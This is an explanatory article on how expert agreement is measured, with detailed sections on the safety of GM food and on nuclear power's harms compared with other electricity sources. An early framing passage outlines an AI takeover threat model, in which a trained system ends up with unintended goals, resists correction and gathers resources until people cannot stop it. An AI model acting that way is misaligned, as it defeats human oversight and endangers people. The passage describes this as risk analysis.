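# How strongly experts agree about GM crops, nuclear power and catastrophic risk from AI

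## What expert agreement is and how it is measured

Expert consensus is the agreement of a large majority of the relevant experts on a stated claim. People who cannot judge the evidence themselves often adopt a belief because experts hold it, which philosophers call deference. Deference is easier on some subjects than on others. Scientific bodies have concluded that the genetically modified foods on the market are as safe as their conventional counterparts, and official assessments find nuclear power no more harmful than other accepted sources of electricity. But artificial intelligence (AI) researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction range from near zero to near certainty.

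Comparing these cases takes some care. People measure agreement in several ways, and they often ask experts about different kinds of claim.

### The three technologies

A genetically modified (GM) crop is one whose DNA scientists have altered by genetic engineering. For example, a gene from a bacterium can make maize produce a protein that kills insects, and another added gene lets soybeans survive a weedkiller. The health worry is that a new protein could be toxic or cause allergies, or that the change could disturb the plant's chemistry in unintended ways. People also worry about the effects on wildlife and about who owns the seed.

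A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat, which produces steam to drive a turbine. The splitting leaves radioactive fragments that keep giving off heat after the operators shut the reactor down. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and radioactive material can escape, as happened at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. A very large dose of radiation kills within days or weeks, while a smaller dose raises the risk of cancer years later. The smaller the dose, the harder it is to measure the added risk.

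Researchers have no standard threshold for how large a disaster caused by AI must be to count as a catastrophe. Some ask about the death of more than 10% of humanity and others about extinction, so any estimate needs a stated threshold. Writers usually describe two routes to catastrophe. One is misuse, in which a person or government directs a capable system towards harm, such as designing a pathogen. The other is loss of control. Developers train systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, which does not guarantee that a system ends up with the goals they intended. A capable enough system with other goals might resist correction and gather resources until people could no longer stop it. No AI catastrophe has happened, so forecasters have no past cases to work from.

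### Surveys, official conclusions and literature reviews

The most direct way to find out whether experts agree is to survey them individually. A survey puts a number on agreement and lets dissenters record their views, but the number depends on who counts as an expert. Around 2008, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked Earth scientists about global warming. According to Pew Research Center's *Elaborating on the Views of AAAS Scientists, Issue by Issue*, 82% called human activity a significant cause, compared with 98% of those with the most direct expertise in climate.

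The number also depends on who replies and on the exact wording, as a newer survey shows. In 2024 Vickers, Adamo and colleagues reported in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* on an attempt to poll large numbers of scientists quickly. They emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries and asked for a response to a single statement, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. About a third (6,807) replied, which is a good rate for this kind of work. The researchers deliberately chose a statement on which scientists surely agree, to learn what a consensus looks like.

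Overall, 93.2% agreed, which is lower than one might expect for a claim this secure. Agreement was 93.5% among physicists, so ignorance outside medicine does not explain the shortfall. Vickers and colleagues suggest other reasons: some scientists hold that nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt, some enjoy being contrary, and some click carelessly. At Argentina's national research council, only 78% agreed. When the team asked again there, using a Spanish sentence that dropped "beyond reasonable doubt" and referred to what the evidence shows, agreement rose above 99%. Agreement was also lower among later replies. It was 95.2% among the first 4,505, which implies about 89% among the rest. If slow repliers agree less than quick ones, people who never reply may agree even less, and in most surveys of scientists a large majority never reply.

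A second measure is the conclusion of an official or scientific body, usually written by a committee that reads the evidence and gives its reasons. Committee members give the question much more thought than people answering a quick survey. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* reports that seven organisations have reviewed GM food and that all seven judge food from approved GM crops safe. They include the US National Academies, the World Health Organization and the Royal Society. Such conclusions do not show how many experts agree with them. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the world's largest general scientific society, is on the list because its board of directors issued a statement, but when pollsters asked its members, 11% called GM food generally unsafe. The seven conclusions also do not come from seven separate investigations,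 since the organisations read much the same studies.

The third measure is a review of the literature, in which researchers gather the published studies and count or weigh their results. This gets closest to the evidence itself. Vickers and colleagues point out that it works badly for finding out what scientists think of one carefully worded statement, because that statement may not appear in any paper. The papers may also span many years, so they may not show what scientists think now. Published results are not a fair sample of all results, since journals and authors prefer some findings to others. For a disaster that has never occurred, a review has few results to count, because the literature consists mostly of arguments and models.

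A list of signatures for or against a claim doesn't measure expert agreement, because it doesn't show what share of the relevant experts signed. More than 300 researchers signed a statement against the claim of consensus on GM safety. Vickers and colleagues reply that this is a tiny share of the world's scientists, particularly as the signatories included lawyers and ethicists. They estimate that there are at least ten million scientists, broadly defined, so a thousand dissenters would be compatible with 99.99% agreement. They make an exception for narrow fields, where 500 dissenting specialists could be a large part of everyone who works on the question.

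### Safety claims and policy claims

A safety claim is a factual claim about how much harm a technology does, often compared with an alternative. A policy claim is about what should be done, and it depends on values and costs as well as facts. The review *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms* makes the safety claim that currently available food from GM crops poses no greater risk to health than conventional food, but adds that each new product needs its own test. Someone could accept this and still want GM crops banned because they dislike seed patents, or think reactors are very safe but oppose building more because they cost too much.

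A survey that asked the same scientists about GM food and nuclear power shows how easily people lose this distinction. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, questioned 3,748 members of the AAAS in autumn 2014 and published the results in January 2015, in *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society*. It had asked 2,002 US adults many of the same questions that August. On GM food, 88% of the scientists and 37% of the public said it was generally safe to eat, the widest gap on any of the 13 issues compared. On nuclear power, 65% of the scientists and 45% of the public favoured building more plants.

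The 88% for GM food and the 65% for nuclear power come from different kinds of question, so the 23-point gap between them is not a difference on one scale. Pew asked whether GM food is safe and whether the country should build more nuclear plants, but not whether nuclear power is safe. Pew Research Center's *2014 Survey of AAAS Members* (2016) contains the full questionnaire, including two other questions that help show how much agreement depends on the kind of claim.

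| Pew's question, shortened | Kind of claim | AAAS members | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is GM food generally safe to eat? | Safety | 88% yes | 37% yes |
| Is food grown with pesticides generally safe to eat? | Safety | 68% yes | 28% yes |
| Should there be more nuclear power plants? | Policy | 65% in favour | 45% in favour |
| Should there be more use of genetically engineered plants to make fuel? | Policy | 78% in favour | 68% in favour |

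On the policy questions, scientists' support was 13 points higher for genetic engineering than for nuclear power. This comparison is rough because the question about engineered plants for fuel is partly about biofuels. The public's answers on genetic engineering differed much more between the safety and policy questions than the scientists' did. Only 37% of the public said GM food was safe, but 68% supported using engineered plants for fuel. The pesticide result shows that scientists do not automatically call food safe whenever they are asked.

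Pew surveyed members of the AAAS, which anyone may join. It invited 19,984 members, and 3,748 (18.8%) took part. About half of those who answered worked in agriculture, biology or medicine, 8% in physics and astronomy, and 7% in engineering. About 72% held a doctorate or a medical equivalent, and the median age was 59. Pew asked for each member's narrower specialty but did not publish the answers, so there is no count of plant geneticists or reactor engineers. The number of reactor engineers must be small, because physicists and engineers together made up 571 of the 3,748, and most people in those fields never work on a reactor.

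Scientists' broad field made little difference to their views on GM food, which 91% of the biomedical scientists called safe. It made more difference on nuclear power, where Pew Research Center found 79% of physicists and 75% of engineers in favour of new plants. Knowing more about reactors could make people worry less about them, or people who already like reactors could be more likely to become physicists and engineers. Working more closely with agriculture doesn't always raise the share who consider GM food safe. *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants* cites an Italian survey in which 81% of the members of agricultural science societies considered it safe, against 54% of the public.

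The 88% agreement on GM food looks like a consensus, or close to one, when compared with the 93% that Vickers and colleagues found for the cause of COVID-19. They warn against comparing figures across methods, so the comparison is only suggestive. They have not yet polled scientists on GM food or nuclear power. Their network, now called the Centre for Scientific Community Opinion Polling and Evaluation (C-SCOPE), has provisional agreement from more than 80 institutions for a phase that runs to 2027.

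Support for nuclear plants changes over time, as one would expect of a policy view. Among AAAS members, it fell from 70% in 2009 to 65% in 2014. Among US adults, it had reached 59% by spring 2025, according to Pew Research Center (2025), only six points below the AAAS members' 2014 level.

### Why agreement is evidence

Theories differ on when a layperson should defer to experts, but a simple voting model shows why expert agreement should count as evidence. Suppose ten experts independently answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being right, and nine say yes. Each expert had a 60% chance of saying yes if the true answer is yes and a 40% chance if it is no, so each yes vote multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each no vote divides them by 1.5. If the odds start even, nine yes votes and one no vote bring them to 1.5 to the power 8, or about 26 to 1. A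 five-to-five split leaves the odds unchanged, so the layperson learns nothing about the answer.

The 26 multiplies a person's starting odds. Someone who started at even odds should now be about 96% confident, while someone who started at ten to one against should now lean towards yes, at 2.6 to 1.

All of this assumes that the experts are independent, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one expert's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. When they aren't independent, the model gives far more confidence than a poll can justify. Its odds depend only on the margin in votes, so 54 to 46 among a hundred experts also gives 26 to 1. For Pew's 88% to 11% on GM food, a margin of nearly 2,900 people, the odds are a number more than 500 digits long.

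Suppose instead that the nine who say yes have all read the same study and are repeating it. They then count as one witness against one dissenter, and the odds fall back to 1 to 1. If the nine come from three laboratories, each with its own shared view, the count is three to one and the odds are 2.25 to 1. Many scientists' views on GM food must be partly second-hand in this way. An astronomer, for example, has not run feeding trials, but may still be a better judge than most people of which colleagues to trust. Vickers and colleagues give this as one reason for polling widely. Another is that a small circle of specialists can become an echo chamber.

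Incentives also weaken the evidence that expert agreement provides. An expert might say "safe" half the time because funders or colleagues expect it, and otherwise give an honest judgement that is right 60% of the time. A "safe" vote then has an 80% chance of occurring if the product is safe and a 70% chance if it is not, so it is weak evidence of safety. Nine such votes against one dissent favour safety by about 2.2 to 1, compared with 26 to 1 if all ten experts judged honestly. The dissent counts for roughly as much as three "safe" votes because it went against the pressure. If the pressure is towards alarm, the same calculation applies with the labels swapped.

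### When experts give probabilities

The voting model requires yes-or-no answers, but AI researchers are mostly asked other kinds of questions. AI Impacts, a project that surveys them, asks for the probability of outcomes such as extinction. Reducing those probabilities to a count of experts on each side can be badly misleading. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and five put it at 20%. A yes-or-no poll would record unanimity, because all ten think a catastrophe probably will not happen. Yet their estimates differ by a factor of 200, and only the lower one is a risk most people would accept calmly.

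Researchers therefore report a typical answer, usually the median, together with a measure of spread, commonly the interquartile range. The median has as many answers above it as below, and the interquartile range holds the middle half of the answers. If eight experts answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 90%, the median is 5% and the middle four answers run from 1% to 20%. The mean is about 21%, higher than six of the eight answers, because the two highest answers raise it. Combining several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule is called pooling. Taking the median and taking the mean are both ordinary pooling rules, but in this example the mean is about four times the median.

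The interquartile range leaves out extreme estimates, such as 90% or 0.1%, and cannot distinguish a gradual spread of answers from two opposed camps. Its width in percentage points can also mislead when estimates are low. A range from 0.1% to 1% is less than one point wide, but its top is ten times its bottom, which matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

Disagreement among experts also differs from the uncertainty in each expert's answer. If ten experts all give an event a 50% chance, they agree perfectly, even though none of them knows whether it will happen.

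## Whether food from GM crops is safe to eat

Scientists doing genetic engineering were the first to raise an alarm about it. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium got out. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone some kinds of experiment, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976, then loosened them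 over the next few years as laboratories handled recombinant bacteria without anyone falling ill.

The worry at Asilomar was escaped microbes, and food from GM crops was still almost twenty years away. By the time it arrived, people in the field were comfortable with the technique. Rabino (2016) describes a 1995 survey of 1,257 scientists in recombinant DNA research, who on the whole favoured developing GM crops and opposed mandatory labels on the food. These scientists worked with the technique themselves, so they were hardly neutral. Almost nobody had eaten food from GM crops in 1995, and most of the evidence on its safety came later.

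### How developers and regulators test GM food

All plants contain natural chemicals, some of which are toxic in large amounts. Green potato skin can cause vomiting, and in the 1980s Sweden banned a conventionally bred potato variety because it had too much of the compounds that cause this. Since ordinary food carries some risk, regulators ask whether a GM food is riskier than the food it would replace. They call this approach substantial equivalence.

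The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, treats "substantial equivalence" as the starting point of a safety assessment rather than its conclusion. The developer looks for differences between the GM plant and a closely related conventional one, then assesses the safety of each difference. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, notes that people often disagree about how large a difference must be before it calls for a detailed assessment.

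The search for differences starts with compositional analysis, in which the developer grows the GM plant and its conventional counterpart side by side and measures their nutrients and known toxins. For a soybean that survives two herbicides, Dow AgroSciences submitted results on 62 components. Statistical tests showed no difference in 29 of them and a difference in 16. Chance alone would produce about two differences in 45 comparisons, so most of the 16 were probably real. They were small, and Dow judged them harmless because the values lay within the range found in other soybeans. That argument is sensible if people already eat soybeans from across that range, though a wide range makes the test easy to pass. Newer methods measure thousands of molecules at once, and the National Academies found that in most cases GM plants differed from their counterparts by less than conventional varieties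 differ from one another.

Some animal tests use a very large dose of the new protein alone. Mice showed no ill effects from an insect-killing protein called Cry1F at 576 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, equivalent to a person eating about a quarter of a cup of the pure protein. This test can't detect unintended changes elsewhere in the plant, so some researchers also feed animals the whole food, usually for 90 days.

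Whole-food tests are much less sensitive. Rats cannot eat a hundred times the normal amount of maize, and with the usual ten males and ten females per group, a trial reliably detects only fairly large effects. In one maize study, the white blood cell count of female rats would have had to rise by about 35% for the researchers to be likely to detect the change. In a rice study, rats ate a diet of 60% rice containing a gene for a toxic kidney-bean protein, and after 90 days the researchers saw no meaningful difference from rats on ordinary rice. When they added extra toxin to the feed, the rats' organs changed. Researchers cannot tell from the result without added toxin whether the amount in the rice was harmless or the test missed the harm.

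Allergies need a separate test, because no animal reliably predicts human allergy. Developers check whether the gene comes from a plant that causes allergies, whether the new protein resembles a known allergen, and whether simulated stomach fluid digests it. Researchers abandoned a soybean containing a Brazil nut protein after testing showed that blood serum from people with nut allergies reacted to it. US regulators allowed a maize called StarLink only in animal feed, because it contained a protein that digested slowly. The maize turned up in human food anyway, and the developer had to withdraw it from all markets. US regulators have since stopped approving such crops for feed alone.

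None of this would reliably catch an allergen unlike any that people have encountered before. A 2004 National Academies report recommended checking for new allergies after GM foods go on sale. According to the academies, nobody had taken any steps towards this by 2016.

### What the National Academies concluded in 2016

The committee had 20 members, including plant scientists, toxicologists, ecologists and social scientists. They examined almost 900 publications, heard 80 speakers and read more than 700 public comments, according to the National Academies. They also examined the original health data instead of relying on earlier official statements.

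Besides laboratory tests, they had two other kinds of evidence, one of which came from farm animals. Between 1983 and 2011, American livestock switched from entirely non-GM feed to mostly GM feed, and a review of those years found that the animals' health and growth did not get worse. The review covered far more animals than any laboratory trial. Most farm animals die young, however, so this evidence can't show effects that take many years to appear.

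The other came from comparing disease in different countries. Americans have eaten food from GM soybeans and maize since 1996, while people in Britain and western Europe have eaten very little of it. If the food caused a common disease, American rates should have begun to climb faster than European ones some time after 1996. The committee looked for this pattern in cancer, coeliac disease, food allergies and autism, and did not find it. Coeliac disease, for example, had begun rising before 1996 and rose similarly in Britain. Gluten, which triggers the disease, comes from wheat, rye and barley, and nobody was growing GM versions of those commercially. For obesity and kidney disease, the committee relied on American trends alone, which also showed no sign of an effect.

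Comparisons like this can rule out large effects but often miss small ones. Cancer can take decades to develop, so some cases may not have appeared yet. Something else might also have lowered American rates at the same time and hidden an increase caused by GM food. The figures describe whole populations, so they cannot show whether the people who ate the most GM food were the ones who fell ill.

With those limits in mind, the committee compared the GM foods on sale with conventional ones and reported "no differences that implicate a higher risk to human health". This is narrower than saying "GM food is safe", because it is only a comparison and covers only the crops then on sale, nearly all of which were engineered to survive a herbicide, kill insects, or both. The committee declined to generalise about genetic engineering as a whole, because other crops, such as those with altered nutrients,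 could raise different problems. It also noted that, for any food, researchers can say with some confidence whether it will make someone ill tomorrow, but much less about whether eating it for decades will shorten a life by a year.

Other bodies have reached similar conclusions about slightly different claims. The World Health Organization (WHO) says that the GM foods on the international market have passed safety assessments and are unlikely to endanger health, but that no single statement can cover the safety of all GM foods. In 2010 the European Commission summarised 25 years of research that it had funded and concluded that genetic modification is not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding. The board of the AAAS said in 2012 that food containing ingredients from GM crops is no riskier than the same food from conventionally improved crops. It also took a policy position by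 opposing mandatory labels.

### The statement that there is no consensus

In 2013 a European association of scientists drew up a statement denying that any consensus exists on GMO safety, and more than 300 people had signed it by that December. Hilbeck, Binimelis and colleagues published it in a journal, with some additions, as *No scientific consensus on GMO safety* (2015). They claim that the evidence is too thin and contradictory to show that GM food is either safe or harmful.

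Much of their case concerns feeding studies. They cite a review in which about as many research groups raised serious concerns about GM maize and soybeans as found them safe, and most of the studies finding them safe came from biotechnology companies or their associates. They say that independent studies are rare, and that some found signs of toxicity that nobody followed up with targeted research. They add that many of the several hundred safety studies on a popular online list measured milk yield or weight gain and could not have revealed toxicity. In the food-safety section of the European Commission's research report, they found only five feeding studies, none of which tested a GM food on sale or ran longer than 90 days.

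Several of these complaints are fair, and the National Academies made some of them too. Their committee criticised feeding trials for using few animals, and for dismissing statistically significant differences as biologically irrelevant without saying beforehand how large a difference would have to be to matter. It called for public funding of independent follow-up studies. But equal numbers of research groups on each side are only a weak sign that the evidence is evenly balanced, since a count gives a careful trial the same weight as a poor one. The committee also had the livestock records and disease trends, which do not depend on the feeding trials.

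Hilbeck and colleagues are right that no study has followed people who eat GM food and compared their health with that of people who don't. They argue that North Americans could not have taken part in such a study because, without labels, nobody knows who ate what. The National Academies accept that long-term studies have not addressed the question directly, but the two sides disagree about how much the comparison between countries can make up for this. That comparison can help detect a large increase in a common disease, but is of little use for detecting a small increase in a rare one.

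Their argument about official bodies is more mixed. They quote a 2001 Canadian expert panel that called it scientifically unjustifiable to presume GM foods safe without rigorous tests, and a British Medical Association report that said many questions about long-term effects remained unanswered. Both documents long predate 2016, and the Canadian panel's objection to skipping tests is compatible with the view that foods that pass them are safe. They also point out that the AAAS board could not speak for its members. That was a good objection when they first made it, but Pew's survey then showed that 88% of the members considered GM food generally safe.

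Finally, they argue that governments would not have agreed on international rules for assessing GM crops unless the risks were real. By their count, 166 governments have ratified the Cartagena Protocol, which allows countries to restrict GM organisms before the science is certain. The ratifications show that governments want each new product tested. Governments also require tests of new medicines, and doctors can still agree that the approved ones work.

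Like any list of signatures, this one cannot show what share of experts dissent. Three hundred names would be 10% of a field of 3,000 people but 0.3% of a field of 100,000. The views of those who did not sign are also hard to infer, because some never heard of the statement, some disagreed with it, and some agreed but avoid petitions.

In Pew's survey, 11 per cent of the 3,748 AAAS members who took part, or about 410 people, said that GM food was generally unsafe. That is more people than had signed the statement worldwide by the end of 2013, and they made a stronger claim than the statement does. A list of only those 410 names would have looked like serious division, even though a large majority in the same survey took the opposite view. The statement does establish that some qualified people disagree and have reasons, and those reasons deserve an answer however many people signed.

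### A two-year rat study and the attempt to repeat it

The most famous study that the statement cites as evidence of harm appeared in September 2012 in the journal *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. Séralini, Clair and colleagues (2014), in *Republished study*, describe following 200 rats for two years, far longer than the usual 90 days. Some rats ate a GM maize called NK603, which survives the herbicide Roundup, as 11%, 22% or 33% of their diet. Others ate the same maize after farmers had sprayed it with Roundup, and others ate ordinary maize and drank water containing Roundup at one of three doses. Including a control group, there were ten groups of each sex, with ten rats in each group.

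The researchers reported kidney and liver damage, earlier deaths and more tumours in the treated rats, and photographs of rats with huge tumours circulated worldwide. Five of the ten control females developed mammary tumours, compared with between six and ten in each treated group of ten. Groups this small can differ widely by chance. If the treatment did nothing, a gap at least as large as that between five in ten and nine in ten would still appear about one time in seven, and the study made nine such comparisons for females alone. With fifty rats in each group, a gap between 50% and 90% would appear by chance less than once in ten thousand trials. Pooling all the treated females gives 72 out of 90 with tumours, which is stronger evidence, but the comparison still depends on the same ten control rats.

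For males the abstract reports up to four times as many large tumours as in the control group. The control males had one.

Harm also did not rise steadily with dose. Males that ate 33% GM maize had fewer liver abnormalities than those that ate 22%. Séralini and colleagues suggest that Roundup disturbs hormones, which can have stronger effects at low doses than at high ones. This is possible, but the hypothesis is harder to test because almost any pattern would fit it. They defend their small groups by saying that they designed a general toxicity study and had no reason to expect cancer. International guidelines for such studies require 20 rats of each sex per group but allow blood tests on only ten, and Monsanto's own 90-day study of the same maize also tested ten. Critics apply a double standard if they accept ten rats when the results are reassuring but not otherwise. The defence is reasonable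 for the blood results, but it does not support the claims about tumours and deaths.

The journal's editor retracted the paper in November 2013. He reported no sign of fraud but considered the results inconclusive because the groups were small and the strain of rat often gets tumours anyway. Journals rarely retract papers for inconclusive results, and the paper's supporters attributed the retraction to industry pressure. *Environmental Sciences Europe* republished the paper in June 2014, noting that this did not imply any judgement of its content. The National Academies also examined the paper and found it inconclusive and its statistics incorrect.

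The better response was to repeat the experiment with more rats, which the European Commission paid for. *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* (Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues, 2019) reports two 90-day trials and one two-year trial of the same GM maize. The feed supplier coded the diets so the laboratory did not know which was which.

| Feature of the two-year study | Séralini and colleagues | Steinberg and colleagues |
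|---|---|---|
| Rats of each sex per group | 10 | 50 for cancer, plus 20 for other long-term effects |
| Strain | Sprague-Dawley | Wistar Han |
| GM maize in diet | 11%, 22% or 33% | 11% or 33% |
| Roundup in drinking water | In three groups of each sex | None |
| Mammary tumours in females | 5 of 10 control rats; 6 to 10 of 10 in treated groups | 22 tumours in 50 control rats; 25 in 49 on 33% GM maize; 19 in 50 on 33% sprayed GM maize |

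They found no harm that they attributed to the maize. However, males on the diet with 33% sprayed GM maize died early more often than control males. Most of the extra deaths were from pituitary tumours, which killed 17 of these males and 12 of the controls. The tumours were no more common in these males (58%) than in the controls (62%). These males had also grown heavier in the second year, and overfed rats are known to get such tumours earlier, which could explain the early deaths. This explanation came after the result, so a sceptic may want more evidence. Females on the same diet died less often than control females, which counts against a general poisoning effect, although that difference could be chance.

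Steinberg and colleagues gave no rats Roundup in water, so they did not test the earlier study's claims about the herbicide alone. All their diets, including the control diet, also contained traces of glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, which weakens their comparison between sprayed and unsprayed maize. But their study provides much stronger evidence than the earlier one on whether this GM maize itself causes tumours in rats. *Variability of control data and relevance of observed group differences* reports that rats fed a different GM maize, MON810, showed no illness or deaths in two shorter trials of 90 days each.

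The larger trial is also relevant to an argument by Sheldon Krimsky, a professor of environmental policy at Tufts University. His 2015 article *An Illusory Consensus behind GMO Health Assessment* compared reviews and official positions and criticised the treatment of scientists who had reported harm. He started from eight scientific reviews, according to the Bioscience Resource Project's *GMO and Health Risks*. He also counted 26 studies from a seven-year period that reported adverse effects or uncertainties in animals fed GM food, according to Naked Capitalism's *The GM Labeling Law to End All Labeling Laws* (2015). Both accounts come from writers who sympathise with him.

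Twenty-six is less striking than it sounds, because feeding trials measure many things, and at the usual threshold about one comparison in twenty will look significant even when there is no real effect. In their two-year trial, Steinberg and colleagues made 800 comparisons of blood chemistry, urine and organ weights between GM-fed and control rats. Fifty were statistically significant. Chance alone would give about 40, though this is only a rough guide because the comparisons overlap. A researcher who wanted to report "differences in GM-fed animals" could have picked any of the fifty. For instance, females in all four GM groups had heavier brains relative to body weight than the control females. The increase was the same at 11% maize as at 33%, as one would expect if the single control group happened to be unusual.

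So a count of studies with worrying findings shows little unless someone also checks whether the same effect keeps appearing, grows with dose and matches visible disease. Krimsky's argument is stronger against people who say that all GM crops, including future ones, are inherently safe and need no testing. Some advocates do talk that way, but the National Academies recommend safety tests for any new variety whose novel traits could be hazardous, including conventionally bred ones.

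### Where agreement is weaker

Scientists agree much less about how GM crops affect the environment than about whether they are safe to eat. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops* (Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues, 2007), which Hilbeck and colleagues cite, reports interviews with 62 Scandinavian scientists about releasing the crops into the environment. Each scientist ranked 36 statements from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and the researchers grouped people with similar rankings, which produced two groups. One group stressed that ecosystems are too complex for anyone to predict the effects, while the other held that GM crops are useful and pose no special risks.

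| Scientists | Effects are unpredictable | Useful, with no unique risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ecologists | 13 | 0 |
| Molecular biologists and related fields | 8 | 22 |
| Public funding | 30 | 9 |
| Some or all funding from the GM industry | 1 | 16 |

These differences are large, though they come from a small, non-random sample. Training may explain part of them. Ecologists study how living things interact in the field and have seen introduced species cause surprises, while molecular biologists work with genes they can control in a laboratory. The funding gap is harder to interpret, because money may change people's views, or companies may hire and fund people who already like GM crops. Field and funding also overlapped so much that Kvakkestad and colleagues could not fully separate their effects in a single analysis. They noticed that the two groups rarely took opposite sides on the same statement.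 More often, one group felt strongly about a statement and the other was fairly indifferent to it.

This evidence suggests that a panel of molecular biologists would overstate how much experts agree about the environmental effects of GM crops. It doesn't show that ecologists think GM food is unsafe to eat, because nobody asked them about food safety.

The official evidence on the environment is also more mixed. The National Academies found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems, but said that long-term changes are difficult to assess. They found that in many places insects had evolved resistance to the crops' toxins and weeds had evolved resistance to glyphosate, which they called a major agricultural problem. They also found no sign that the crops had delivered the promised faster growth in US yields.

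Official bodies disagree about whether the herbicide glyphosate causes cancer. This bears on GM crops because soybeans that tolerate glyphosate carry more of its residue when farmers spray them, although farmers spray it on other crops too. In 2015 the WHO's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. Later that year the European Food Safety Authority considered it unlikely to cause cancer in people. They differ partly because the cancer agency asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators ask whether it does so at the doses people receive. Canada's health agency complained that the classification took no account of exposure. The bodies also interpreted the animal evidence differently. The National Academies described the disagreement among expert committees as significant.

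Industry's part in the glyphosate literature has made the dispute worse. In late 2025 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted a much-cited review from 2000 that had found Roundup safe for people, after documents from lawsuits indicated that Monsanto employees had helped to write it without being listed as authors. The review was about the herbicide, so the retraction does not affect the feeding trials of GM maize or the comparison of disease rates, but it does give sceptics good reason to ask who wrote a reassuring paper. For GM food, part of the answer is that public money paid for the largest trial of NK603, and that cancer registries and health surveys collect their figures without reference to GM crops.

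Experts and governments also disagree about how much testing to demand. European law requires a 90-day rat study for each new GM crop, even when the EU's own scientists see no need for one. In the 2024 *Assessment of genetically modified maize MON 94804*, for example, the expert panel did not consider animal studies necessary, but the company still had to supply one. The National Academies note that such rules serve partly to maintain public trust. They would prefer regulators to look at a plant's new traits, whatever method produced them. The Academies see no health reason to make labels compulsory, but regard the choice as one of values, which science cannot settle.

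European policy has since moved some way towards regulating by trait. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on rules for new genomic techniques, which include editing a plant's own genes without adding any from unrelated species. Under the deal, plants with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding would be exempt from most GM rules. Plants that tolerate herbicides or make known insecticides would not qualify. Those two traits have by far the longest safety record as food, but most disputes over weeds, insects and spraying concern them.

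## How dangerous nuclear power is compared with other electricity

Regulators judge a GM food against the food it would replace. It makes sense to compare nuclear power with other sources of electricity in the same way, since a country that closes a reactor usually has to get the power from somewhere else. But the European Union used a different test for its "taxonomy", a list of activities that investment funds may count as environmentally sustainable. To qualify, an activity has to help with one environmental goal, such as limiting climate change, and do "no significant harm" to the others.

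An expert group advising the European Commission agreed that nuclear plants emit almost no greenhouse gases while running, but it could not rule out significant harm, largely because no country had long experience of disposing of the most radioactive waste. The Commission then asked its own scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, for a fuller study. *Technical assessment of nuclear energy* (2021) found no science-based evidence that nuclear power does more harm to health or the environment than electricity sources already on the EU's list of sustainable activities, such as wind, solar and hydropower.

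Comparing nuclear power with other sources of electricity does not settle whether it meets the legal standard of doing no significant harm. SCHEER (2021), the EU's scientific committee on health and environmental risks, objected that a technology can do less harm than an alternative and still do significant harm. Pistner and Englert (2021), in *Nuclear Power and the „do no significant harm” criteria*, a paper for the German environmental research group Öko-Institut, added that some of the comparison technologies have done significant harm, so matching them is little evidence of meeting the standard. They are right about the law, but the comparison is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a reactor is more dangerous than whatever would replace it.

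### Harm from normal operation

For normal operation, the Joint Research Centre relied mainly on life-cycle assessments, in which researchers add up the emissions, land, water and waste from every stage, from mining the uranium to dismantling the plant, and divide by the electricity produced. Nuclear power's greenhouse gas emissions were similar to those of hydropower and wind. Its emissions of nitrogen oxides, sulphur dioxide and fine particles were similar to or lower than those of wind and solar power, and it needed much less land than either.

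Routine operation of nuclear power gives the average member of the public about 0.2 microsieverts of radiation a year, compared with about 2,400 from natural sources such as rocks and cosmic rays. The sievert is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for how much harm each type of radiation does. People near mines and reprocessing plants may receive higher doses, but these would have to be thousands of times the average to match the natural dose.

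Most of the toxic pollution comes from mining and processing the ore. SCHEER noted that seven countries outside Europe supply about 90% of the EU's uranium, so European rules do little to protect people living near the mines. BASE (2021), Germany's federal office for the safety of nuclear waste, made the same complaint. The complaint is fair, although wind turbines and solar panels also need mined materials, often from outside Europe.

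Reactors also heat the water they use for cooling. A large plant on a river can take in up to 200,000 cubic metres an hour and return it about 10°C warmer. The Joint Research Centre thought this mattered less on the coast, where the sea dilutes the heat. SCHEER replied that warm water can damage coral reefs and other life in shallow seas, but it broadly accepted that the non-radioactive effects of nuclear power are comparable to those of other sources on the list.

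### Deaths per unit of electricity

The most often quoted death rates are those Hannah Ritchie compiled for Our World in Data in *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (2020, since updated). They are deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour (TWh) of electricity. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per TWh |
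|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

Air pollution causes nearly all the deaths from coal. Hydropower's figure comes mostly from one disaster, the 1975 collapse of the Banqiao dam and others nearby in China. Ritchie uses an estimate of 171,000 deaths, which includes the famine and disease that followed. Using other researchers' count of 26,000 would lower hydropower's figure to about 0.2.

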